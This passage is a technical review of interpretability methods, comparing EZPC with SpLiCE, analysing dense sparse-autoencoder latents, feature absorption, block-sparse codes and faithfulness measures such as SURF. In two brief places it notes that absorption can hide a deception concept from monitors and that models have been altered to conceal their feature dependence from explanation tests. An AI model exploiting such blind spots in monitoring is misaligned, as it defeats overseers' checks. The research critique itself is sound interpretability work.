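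The large gap between EZPC and SpLiCE can't be attributed to sparsity alone. Ozdemir and colleagues ran SpLiCE at its default settings, and it loses less accuracy when allowed to use more concepts. The two methods also have different aims. EZPC trains on CLIP's class scores, whereas SpLiCE reconstructs the image vector without using any classes, and Rocchi and colleagues classify it as primarily a tool for interpretation. A fairer test would change only EZPC's sparsity, by adding a penalty, but the ablations don't include this test.

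Agreement matters more than accuracy for faithfulness. On ImageNet-1k, EZPC is only five points less accurate than CLIP, but it chooses a different label for 28 percent of images. For those images, the list of concepts explains a decision that CLIP didn't make. Even among CLIP's fifty highest-ranked classes, EZPC ranks only about 77 percent of pairs in the same order. Ozdemir and colleagues blame the semantic ambiguity of large label sets, which may explain the errors but doesn't make the lists more faithful to CLIP.

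EZPC is also fast, because it needs only a matrix multiplication, while SpLiCE solves an optimisation problem for each image. On an Nvidia H100 GPU, the median time per image was 5.77 milliseconds for CLIP, 5.90 for EZPC and 338.51 for SpLiCE. But SpLiCE's decomposition step took only 4.50 milliseconds by itself, so adding it to CLIP's encoding time should give about 10. Ozdemir and colleagues don't explain the remaining 328 milliseconds, and much of the gap may come from the implementation they ran rather than from sparse coding.

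### What it costs to keep the names

Raising λ makes EZPC imitate CLIP more closely, but the concept names then fit less well. On ImageNet-100, the harmonic mean rises from 0.358 at λ = 0.01 to 0.682 at λ = 1 and 0.695 at λ = 10, then levels off. In the examples that Ozdemir and colleagues show, the top concepts at λ = 1 suit the image, while unrelated ones appear among them at λ = 100. This fits the rotation argument, which holds that many sets of directions reproduce CLIP's scores about equally well. When the matching loss has little weight, training does little to favor the sets that fit the phrases. Ozdemir and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly by looking at such examples, and they report no measure of concept relevance at each setting.

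Even at λ = 1, the average cosine between a learned direction and the text vector it started from is only 0.65. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts keep their meaning. But the average cosine between the text vectors of two different phrases is 0.69, so a learned direction is, on average, less similar to its own phrase than two different phrases are to each other. It may still be closer to its own phrase than to any other, but the reported figures aren't enough to tell.

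The authors acknowledge that some lists contain irrelevant concepts. For the cardinal, the top ten correctly include "a red crest on the head" but also include "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs). They suggest noise in CLIP's embeddings and gaps in the vocabulary as possible causes. In their supplementary examples, the same phrases also appear for quite different birds. "A red crest on the head" is in four of six lists, including those for the American goldfinch, which is yellow, and the green violetear, a hummingbird. "A checkered or solid red sauce" is in three. These lists average over nine images per class, which evidently doesn't remove such errors.

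### Other methods that rank dense scores

Several other methods rank concepts without requiring a sparse code, but most of them accept only part of EZPC's argument. One family descends from TCAV, a 2018 method that measures how a class score changes when the activation moves in a concept's direction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, apply the idea to ordinary image classifiers. Their method, FaithTrace, learns a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's image space. For each candidate text t, it finds the direction uₜ in which the features become more similar to the text, and calculates

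influence of t on class k = ∇yₖ · uₜ

FaithTrace ranks 130 candidate descriptions by influence, which is the rate at which the class score rises along a description's direction. It shows those with the largest positive influence and applies no sparsity penalty.

FaithTrace provides good evidence that the quantity used for ranking matters. Yamauchi and colleagues compared it with a method that picks the text most similar to the image in CLIP's space. For the classifier ResNet-50, that text had a negative influence in 39 percent of cases, so moving towards it lowered the score of the class it was meant to explain. FaithTrace's rate was 4 percent, which is unsurprising because the test uses the same quantity as the selection. However, influence measures what more of a concept would do to the score, not how much the concept contributed to it. A text can therefore rank high even if the image shows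 little of it, and the influences don't add up to the prediction.

Bottleneck models built on CLIP similarities also have dense scores, but their designers often add sparsity elsewhere. One baseline in *AnyBottle* (2026) limits the final layer to 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) treats it as a problem that related concepts tend to activate together, and merges them into a sparse set of groups. The method in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) is closer to EZPC. It estimates each concept's importance with DeepSHAP, a standard attribution method, and shows the top five, though according to the paper, many factors besides the presence of an object can raise or lower a CLIP score.

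The method most similar to EZPC comes from Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), who disagree with its approach to sparsity. Their method, described in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, also multiplies an image-side activation by a text-side one for each concept. But it first sets negative activations to zero, because two negative numbers have a positive product, and an image and a label could otherwise match because of a concept that neither has. EZPC allows such matches. Shi and colleagues then add only the five largest products, so a list of five concepts accounts for the whole score.

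They also show that dense bottlenecks can have low accuracy when limited to a few concepts. With five effective concepts per class, LaBo and LM4CV, two earlier models based on CLIP similarities, averaged 47.4 and 18.9 percent accuracy over four datasets, compared with 71.1 percent for Shi and colleagues' model. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because it can choose a different set of five concepts for each image, while the older models have fixed weights. Still, LM4CV's 3.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet suggests that its evidence is spread over far more than five concepts.

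For zero-shot classification, however, Shi and colleagues drop the limit of five and add up all the non-negative products. In a user study on ImageNet images, participants saw the top five concepts from this version and the top five from SpLiCE. They found the concepts from Shi and colleagues' version more relevant to the image in 55 percent of cases and more informative in 56 percent. So a ranked list taken from a long sum did at least as well with participants as one from a sparse code. The margin is small, though, and the methods differ in more than sparsity, since Shi and colleagues trained theirs with labels from an object detector.

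The closest thing to a controlled test comes from language models. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches small concept layers to pretrained text models and ranks concepts by contribution, much as EZPC does. It trains the layers with penalties on large activations, diffuse evidence and redundant concepts, and compares them with a version trained without penalties. To check whether the ranking identifies concepts the model relies on, it deletes the top-ranked concepts and compares the drop in the label's probability with the drop from deleting the same number at random.

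The results differ by task. In emotion classification, deleting the top ten concepts lowered the probability by 0.37 in the version without penalties and by 0.28 in the version with them, while random deletion had almost no effect on either. In sorting news by topic, deleting the top concepts lowered the probability by only 0.05 more than random deletion did without penalties, and by 0.40 more with them. Ranjbar and colleagues also trained a version on the language model Qwen to fill in missing verbs. It remained dense, with about 546 of 768 concepts active, yet deleting the top-ranked concepts changed the predicted word 36 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for random deletions. A ranking can therefore pick out influential concepts in a dense layer, but, as in the news task, it doesn't always find a few that account for much of the prediction. Ranjbar and colleagues add that even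 a large effect shows only that the model relies on those dimensions, not that each one stands for a clean concept.

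## The case that networks also compute with dense signals

Some latents in sparse autoencoders trained on language models are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads), even though training penalises the autoencoder for using many latents at once. Some researchers have added penalties to remove these dense latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of them represent signals that are active in the language model itself nearly all the time. If they are right, a code that has to be sparse everywhere leaves out part of the computation.

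### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for it.

To find out where dense latents come from, they trained their own autoencoders on the model's final layer. They identified the subspace that the dense latents span, removed it from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If the training procedure caused dense latents, the new autoencoder should have developed them again, but it developed far fewer. Removing the subspace of an equally large set of ordinary latents had no such effect, and the result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't eliminate the dense latents either, as their number levelled off within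 about 100,000 steps.

So the density comes from the model's activations. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses these directions, and it can't distinguish one signal that is always on from many sparse signals that share a few directions. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are mixtures of such sparse signals.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The reason is probably that a latent can't be negative. To represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line, the autoencoder needs one latent for each half. For each latent i, Sun and colleagues compute

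sᵢ = the maximum over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is a latent's encoder direction and d its dictionary direction. For an opposed pair both cosines are near −1, so the product is near 1. (Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found none.) Most latents that are active on more than 30 percent of tokens score above 0.9, and the pattern also holds in GPT-2 and for a second type of autoencoder. Activation frequencies therefore understate how dense the underlying signals are. Two opposed latents that are each active on 40 percent of tokens, and never together, represent one signal that is on for 80 percent of them.

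### What the dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sort the dense latents they can explain into six classes:

| Class | What the latents follow | How a latent qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context | The topic under discussion, which differs from text to text | When steering changes the topic, over 75% of changes go the expected way |
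| Entropy | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect the output least |
| Initial letter | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Part of speech | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | The word class predicts its activity with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
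| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine with that direction above 0.75 |

Some of these have an obvious reason to be dense. A model must track how far it is into a sentence to place a full stop correctly, so position matters at every token. Latents that track position in sentences and paragraphs are most common before layer 10. Those for initial letters become dense only in the final layer, where 21 of them make up a fifth of all dense latents, which implies a total of about a hundred in that layer. Each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so together they add ten or more active latents to the average token, as many as a typical explanation shows.

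Correlations like these don't establish that the model relies on a latent, so Sun and colleagues intervened on two of the classes. The entropy class involves directions that have almost no direct effect on the output matrix's result, which is a score for every possible next token. Such a direction can still matter because a normalisation step just before the output matrix divides the activation by its overall size. A large component along one of these directions therefore makes everything else smaller, which moves the token scores closer together. The output then has higher entropy, meaning that the model is less certain and spreads probability over more tokens.

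Sun and colleagues held the component along each latent's direction at a constant value. For some latents, this changed the entropy far more than it did for 50 randomly chosen ones. One opposed pair stood out, and removing its signal lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when they also held the normalisation factor fixed, as the mechanism predicts. Other latents in the class had almost no effect, so not all of them regulate entropy.

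This result also shows a problem with ranking dense scores. An entropy latent influences how confident the model is, but it contributes almost nothing directly to any token's score, so it would never appear in a top-n list.

Latents in the context class seem to separate different topics in different texts. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether these latents affect Gemma's output, Sun and colleagues had it continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other, then asked a second language model which topic the continuation resembled. For several pairs in the middle layers, when steering changed the second model's answer, the change was usually in the expected direction. For the most successful pairs, the second model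 rated only 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when its example passages came from the same text, but 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions act as registers that hold the current topic. If so, no fixed label would be correct at any level of sparsity. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because a continuation naturally resembles passages from its own text more than passages from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the latents might have a constant but very abstract meaning.

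These explanations cover less than half of the dense latents, and most of the evidence comes from one model. The principal-component latents form a class, but their meaning is unknown. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a dense latent in their own autoencoder that was active on 20 percent of tokens and had no meaning they could discern. Even the explained latents may not match the model's own signals one to one. Dense latents are active together so often that many sets of axes would reconstruct their shared subspace about equally well, so a single latent may combine signals such as sentence position and paragraph position.

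### Concepts with more than one dimension

A signal can also be spread over several directions that can only be interpreted together. The best-known example is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days around a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic.

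A circle suits this task because adding days becomes a rotation. With Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at about 51 degrees, Wednesday at 103, and Sunday at −51. Neither coordinate is enough alone. The horizontal one, for example, is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish them. A sparse autoencoder might use seven latents, one for each day. Every token would then have a perfectly sparse description, but the latents' values wouldn't show that the days form a cycle. That information would be in the angles between the dictionary's directions, which explanations normally don't include.

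Researchers disagree about how much of the circle is meaningful. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the parts of the circle between the days represent anything. They averaged the activations for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations along it at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between.

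Time of day didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

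Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that lie on a circle. This favours sparse codes, because one latent per day can represent seven states, and a weaker activation can represent a move towards the centre. They also cite a finding that Llama does calendar arithmetic with ordinary base-10 addition, which would make the circle less important. But they don't regard the circle as an accident, and they point out that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. Colour or the orientation of a line may behave differently.

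### Sparsity over groups of directions

It is possible to accept that concepts have several dimensions and still insist on sparsity. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this by changing what the code has to use sparingly. They assume that an activation is the sum of a few parts, each a point on a low-dimensional surface such as a circle or a sphere. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into G blocks of b directions and look for a code that minimises

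½‖v − Dz‖² + λ × (the number of blocks in use)

Only a few blocks can be active at once, but within an active block all b coordinates can take any value, including negative ones. The length of the block's code indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its direction indicates which version of the concept it is. In a block for curve orientation, for example, the length would show that there is a curve and the direction would show which way it bends.

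Finding the exact best solution is intractable here too, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations. The "vanilla" version computes all the blocks and keeps the k longest. The "Grassmannian" version does the same but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The "group lasso" version removes every block shorter than a fixed length θ and shortens the rest by θ.

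Applying the penalty to the whole block preserves the block's direction. For example, a block with coordinates (3, 4) has length 5. With θ = 1, the group lasso shortens it to (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4 and points in the same direction. An ordinary sparsity penalty that subtracts 1 from each coordinate gives (2, 3), which points in a slightly different direction. If the direction represents an orientation, the ordinary penalty changes that orientation.

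Fel and colleagues first tested their methods on artificial data made by summing points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block recovered. The three versions recovered 93 to 97 percent, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The test favours blocks because the data fit their built-in assumptions exactly, and because the score counts only one latent when an autoencoder divides a circle among several.

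The results on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, are more informative because nobody designed its activations to suit the method. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy, including the bits that specify which entries are active. Specifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000, with three directions per block, takes about 78 bits, while specifying 30 active latents out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits for the same number of coordinates. But the coordinates within each block also take bits to describe, so bigger blocks don't always give shorter descriptions. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level the researchers tried, and blocks of two to four directions did best. Blocks with 16 dimensions available used only about three on average.

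They also revisited the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves of one orientation, and sparse autoencoders had revealed latents for the orientations in between. A single block covered every orientation. In DINOv3, one block tracked the amount of sunlight on twelve different rendered objects as the sun moved, and another tracked their shadows.

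These results show that blocks describe activations compactly, but not that later layers use them. The main causal evidence is a set of example images from SDXL, an image generator, in which movement within a block changed the appearance of a pretzel or a hat. Fel and colleagues also doubt that blocks suit language models, where concepts may form hierarchies or unfold over time. Blocks don't solve the problem of dense latents either. A signed code could represent an opposed pair with one entry instead of two, but a signal that is always on would still use one of the few permitted blocks on every token.

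### Merging concepts when the code is too sparse

A sparse autoencoder can learn the wrong dictionary even if every concept in the network is sparse and has a single direction. This can happen when the autoencoder allows fewer active latents than the number of concepts the network combines.

Suppose "dog" and "grass" have perpendicular directions of length one, 60 percent of dog pictures also contain grass, and the code can use only one latent per picture. A pure dog latent misses the grass, so its average squared error on dog pictures is 0.6. A latent that adds the dog direction and 0.6 of the grass direction has an error of 0.16 when there is grass and 0.36 when there isn't, for an average of 0.24. Training therefore favours the mixture, which adds some of the grass direction to the reconstruction of every dog picture, including those without grass.

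Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five artificial concepts, two of which were active on average. One concept tended to occur with each of the others. An autoencoder that averaged two active latents found all five directions. One that averaged 1.8 moved away from the correct directions during training, even though it had started from them, and its latents for the other four concepts each picked up part of the correlated concept. When the correlations were negative, those latents picked up a negative amount of it instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that, in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter concept.

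In a larger simulation with 50 concepts, an average of 11 of them active, an autoencoder limited to 5 active latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, whereas the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and here they would choose the wrong dictionary by doing so. Allowing 18 active latents also produced mixtures of concepts, but many latents remained correct, whereas allowing too few affected every latent.

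No one knows how many concepts are active at once in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the number from the average absolute cosine between an autoencoder's dictionary directions, since latents that contain parts of the same concepts point in more similar directions. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this average rises sharply when fewer than about 200 latents are active per token. Autoencoders with around 200 active latents also did best when the researchers used a few latents at a time to classify text. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents per token. The estimate is rough because the average cosine sometimes hardly changes over a wide range of active latent counts, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust it more to rule out bad settings than to find the best one.

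If sparse codes for even small language models need about 200 concepts, they are much longer than the 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed for readers. A faithful sparse code would then need ranking and shortening before anyone could read it, much like a list of dense scores. SpLiCE can't merge concepts because its directions are fixed phrases.

### Absorption of general concepts

The second distortion arises when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so both concepts are present whenever it occurs. Suppose perpendicular unit vectors s and h represent "starts with S" and "short", so that the activation is s + h. The natural code uses both latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. But if the "short" latent points along s + h, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength 1.41. Both codes have zero error, but the second has a lower sparsity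 penalty, so training pushes the "starts with S" latent to stay inactive on this word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

They first produced it with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the first latent was inactive whenever the second concept was present, and the second latent's direction absorbed the first's.

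The "short" example comes from a real autoencoder in Gemma Scope. One of its latents seems to detect words that start with S, but it is inactive on "short", and a latent for that word is active instead. The model's raw activations still encode the first letter, since a simple linear classifier trained on them, which is close to a dense concept score, recognised it correctly. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the letter, but removing only the part of the latent that didn't point along the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

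Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They consider this a serious problem for monitoring models for bias or deception. A latent may seem to represent deception in general but be inactive for a specific kind of deception that has its own latent. A concept's absence from a sparse explanation is therefore weak evidence that the network didn't represent it.

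Absorption was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Allowing more active latents reduces absorption, but the general latents then activate on more of the wrong words. The first-letter latents were most accurate with 25 to 100 active latents per token, well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour, so the best number may depend on the concept. Using a larger dictionary also has limits. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) that no combination of ReLU latents that must all be active can isolate a concept exactly if examples outside the concept lie between examples of it. They expect this to be a particular problem when separating a specific concept from the rest of a general one.

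### How far better training helps

Both distortions result from the training objective, so a better objective might prevent them. One option for preventing merging is JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own activation threshold instead of fixing the total number of active latents. In the simulation with 11 active concepts, it ended up with close to 11 active latents over a wide range of penalty strengths. On Gemma-2-2b, it performed much better than a fixed total when many latents were active, but about equally badly when few were. The sparsity setting therefore still has to be chosen, but it can be less precise.

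The remedies for absorption use training objectives that favor keeping general latents active. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and co-workers introduced in 2025, require a small part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation before the rest is added. *Tree SAE*, by Cao and colleagues, goes further by arranging latents in layers and allowing a specific latent to be active only if its general "parent" is active. It also sums the reconstruction errors measured after each layer.

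Suppose the input is "short", with the general latent "starts with S" in the first layer and the specific latent "short" in the second. If the general latent is active, the first layer leaves a squared error of 1 and the second removes it, for a total of 1. If the general latent is inactive, the first layer leaves an error of 2. The specific latent then has to stay inactive as well, so the second layer also leaves 2. The total is 4, so absorption no longer has an advantage.

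Cao and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind only partly solved the problem, and that their method matches or improves on the best of them for absorption. But each latent has only one parent. "Short" is both an adjective and a word that starts with S, and the tree can guarantee that one of those general latents is active alongside the latent for "short", but not both. Active parents also count toward the limit on active latents, so avoiding absorption makes the code for a word like "short" less sparse.

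Cao and colleagues also show that a hierarchy can look better than it is. A latent for times and dates appeared to be the parent of one for American political parties because it was weakly active whenever the party latent was. The dense principal-component latent was active so often that it seemed to be the parent of many latents with unrelated meanings.

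## Whether a short ranked list accounts for the prediction

An explanation shows the reader only a few of a network's signals, whether those signals are sparse or dense. EZPC shows ten concepts out of several thousand, and Ozdemir and colleagues argue that ranking concepts by contribution is enough to make such a list faithful. To support this, they test how the prediction changes when they remove the top concepts.

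### Removing the top concepts

They ran the tests on 5,000 images from ImageNet-100. For each image, they subtracted the n largest contributions from EZPC's class score, then recorded how far the score fell and whether the predicted class changed. For comparison, they also removed ten concepts at random.

| Concepts removed | Mean drop in the class score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
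| Top 1 | 0.0306 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.0816 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.1263 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.2256 | 16.9% |
| Random 10 | close to 0 | 1.4% |

Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that the top concepts are causally responsible for the predictions, and that explanations therefore don't need sparsity.

The drops in the score can't support this conclusion, because they follow from the way the test works. EZPC's score is a sum of contributions. If c₍₁₎ is the largest contribution, c₍₂₎ the next largest and so on, removing the top n lowers the score by exactly

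c₍₁₎ + c₍₂₎ + … + c₍ₙ₎

The effect of removing the top n concepts has to grow with n as long as the contributions are positive. It also has to be larger than the effect of removing n random concepts, because no other n concepts have a larger total contribution. Removing ten random concepts out of 4,751 takes away only 0.2 percent of the total on average. All of this would be true of any dictionary, and shuffling the labels so that "a swan" became "a shark cage" would leave every number in the table the same.

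The share of changed predictions is more informative, since it also depends on the scores of the other classes. But random concepts are a weak baseline. An average image activates 490 of the 4,751 concepts, so ten chosen at random include only about one active concept. Removing ten random *active* concepts would be a fairer comparison, but Ozdemir and colleagues didn't try it. The closest available comparison is removing only the top concept, which changes 5.9 percent of predictions. The ranking seems to pick out concepts that matter more than most, though by a smaller margin than 16.9 against 1.4 percent suggests.

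Ozdemir and colleagues don't specify whether they also removed the concepts from the rival classes' scores, but their other figures suggest that they did. On ImageNet-100, the divergence between EZPC's and CLIP's class probabilities averages 6.1 × 10⁻⁶. If they calculated this as they did in training, EZPC's class scores are typically off by only 0.003 or 0.004 relative to one another. Errors this small change the label of 7 percent of images, so the winning class must often lead by no more than about 0.01. Subtracting 0.0306 from the winner's score alone would therefore change far more than 5.9 percent of predictions. So the rivals probably lose nearly as much as the winner, which would mean that the top concepts mostly support several classes at once and do little to decide between them.

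Whatever the exact procedure, 83 percent of predictions stay the same when the top ten concepts, the ones shown to the reader, are removed and the other 4,741 are kept. Ozdemir and colleagues don't report the opposite test, which would keep only the top ten and check whether the label stays the same. There is therefore no direct evidence that those ten concepts are enough to produce the prediction.

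The word "causally" also needs care. Ozdemir and colleagues write that CLIP uses the top concepts to make its decisions, but the test only subtracts terms from EZPC's sum and does not change anything inside CLIP. EZPC and CLIP usually choose the same label on this dataset, so the results may well be evidence about CLIP, but only indirectly.

### How much the top ten cover

Ozdemir and colleagues don't report coverage, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The top ten concepts contribute 0.2256 in total. A concept counts as active if it contributes more than 0.01, so 490 active concepts must contribute at least 4.9, and the top ten account for less than about 5 percent of the positive evidence. The median image has only 190 active concepts, which contribute at least 1.9. With that figure, the top ten account for less than about 12 percent.

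The contributions are also fairly even. The largest averages 0.031, and the sixth to tenth average 0.020. No point in the top ten separates important concepts from unimportant ones. If later concepts contribute no more than 0.020 each, it would take at least 120 concepts to reach half of 4.9, so extending the list to 20 or 30 would not help much.

This estimate has several limits:

- It divides one average by another, so it isn't the average coverage of individual images. The gap between the mean and the median shows that some images activate far more concepts than others, and a list could cover most of the evidence for an image with few active concepts.
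- It treats every active concept as if it contributed only 0.01 and leaves out all the smaller positive contributions. Correcting either of these would lower the coverage.
- It leaves out negative contributions, which Ozdemir and colleagues don't report. If these cancel much of the positive total, the top ten could make up a larger share of the final score.
- It concerns the score of one class. The top ten could account for more, or less, of that class's lead over the runner-up.

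The last of these matters most for the claim that rankings are enough. If EZPC ranked concepts by how much they add to the lead, far fewer concepts might account for most of that lead. The published results don't show whether this is the case.

### The same scores with a different ranking

Another problem is that the coverage of the top ten depends on the choice of concept axes. Rotating EZPC's axes changes the contributions and therefore the coverage of any list. It doesn't change the class scores, because they depend on A only through AAᵀ. Replacing A with AR, where R is any rotation, gives ARRᵀAᵀ, which equals AAᵀ because RRᵀ is the identity matrix.

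Rotating the axes can change how much of the score one concept covers. Suppose there are two concepts, with activations of 3 and 4 for the image and 2 and 1 for the label. The contributions are 6 and 4, for a total of 10, so the first concept covers 60 percent of the score. Rotating the axes so that the first one points in the direction of the image's activations changes the image's activations to 5 and 0 and the label's to 2 and −1. The contributions are then 10 and 0, so the total is still 10, but the first concept covers all of it.

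The same method works with 4,751 concepts. For any image and label, one rotation attributes the whole score to a single concept, while another gives all 4,751 concepts equal contributions, so any ten of them cover 0.2 percent. The second rotation exists because, by a standard result in linear algebra, any symmetric matrix can be rotated so that its diagonal entries are all equal. Ozdemir and colleagues describe EZPC's explanations as faithful "by construction" because the contributions add up to the score, but they also add up to it under each of these rotations.

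Training narrows the choice of rotation because EZPC rescales each concept direction to length one after every epoch. This rules out rotations that would change those lengths, probably including the most extreme ones. But it adds only one condition per concept, and a rotation of thousands of axes has far more degrees of freedom than that. The remaining constraints come from the matching loss, which ties each direction to its phrase.

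A sparsity penalty would also narrow the choice of axes, because a rotation doesn't change the class scores but usually changes how many concepts are active. This is a better argument for sparsity than the reader's convenience, since it gives a reason to prefer one exact explanation to another. But the sparsest axes may not be the ones the network uses, because the network's own concepts may not be sparse, and too strong a penalty can merge concepts.

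### Testing the explanation instead of deleting from it

In a 2026 paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, Kumar and Ahuja reject removal tests altogether. They reviewed methods that automatically discover concepts without labels and found that each new method came with its own measure of faithfulness, but nobody had compared these measures with one another. Some measures removed concepts by painting over parts of the image in grey, others by filling those parts with plausible content, and others by setting weights or concept activations to zero.

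Setting a concept to zero may remove it incompletely, produce unrealistic activations, or affect other concepts. Averaging over all the concept's plausible values would be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation. Unrealistic inputs also make deception possible. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers hid a model's dependence on certain features by changing its behaviour on such inputs, while the model still used those features on normal ones.

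EZPC's score is a plain sum, so its removal test avoids the problem of unrealistic activations, but overlapping concepts can still distort the result. For an image of the sea, subtracting "a beach" leaves similar evidence in "reefs" and other coastal phrases, so the prediction may survive even if the idea of a coast was essential to it. This overlap works in EZPC's favour, since the 83 percent of predictions that survive may partly reflect near-synonyms outside the top ten. But a reader who sees only one of twenty similar phrases still doesn't know how much their shared idea contributed.

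Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, uses a plain sum to turn an explanation into class scores. For each class i, the explanation has K concepts. If pᵢₖ is how strongly concept k is present in the input and αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation assigns to it, the reconstructed class score is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖpᵢₖ

The formula has no trainable parameters that could make up for a poor explanation. SURF compares ŷ with the real output across all classes in two ways. One is the average absolute error in the class scores. The other converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 means the probabilities are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

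To test SURF, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of quality was known in advance. The model was a ResNet-50 they had trained further on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals. The perfect explanation used the model's own final-layer weights, with one concept per class. The second kept those directions but assigned random importances. The third used random directions and random importances. They compared SURF with the measures that accompany two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. The table gives the error in the probabilities.

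| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF's score gets worse at each step. ICE's measure never uses the importances, so its score can't reflect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small neural network to turn the concept scores back into activations, and it gave the random explanation a much better score than the perfect one. A measure that relies on a second network may assess that network more than the explanation.

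The test also shows that matching the model's labels is not enough to establish that an explanation accounts for its predictions. With random importances, the reconstructed scores still gave the model's label for 97.5 percent of images, although the probabilities were almost entirely wrong. The same limitation applies to figures such as the 93 percent agreement between EZPC and CLIP.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods, each with five concepts (or small groups of directions) per class. These are the results for the ResNet-50:

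| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same label as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The sparse autoencoder did best here, but not consistently. Its error rose to 0.567 on another image classifier, VGG11, where it matched the model's label for only 62 percent of images. On a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, its reconstruction differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, while the model's own average error was 5.14 years.

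The methods differ in many ways besides sparsity, so these results don't show that sparsity makes explanations faithful. Most of the methods extract each class's concepts only from images of that class, which Kumar and Ahuja think is why they fail on images of other classes. The sparse autoencoder instead uses one dictionary for all classes.

Longer lists did not reliably help. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD, which both represent a concept as a group of directions, improved steadily before levelling off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, and the other methods got worse or barely improved. Adding concepts can add errors if a method assigns them the wrong importance.

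### What SURF would make of EZPC

Kumar and Ahuja exclude concept bottleneck models from their comparison because these models replace the original network instead of explaining it. EZPC makes its own predictions from concept scores, as a bottleneck model does, but Ozdemir and colleagues present it as an explanation of CLIP.

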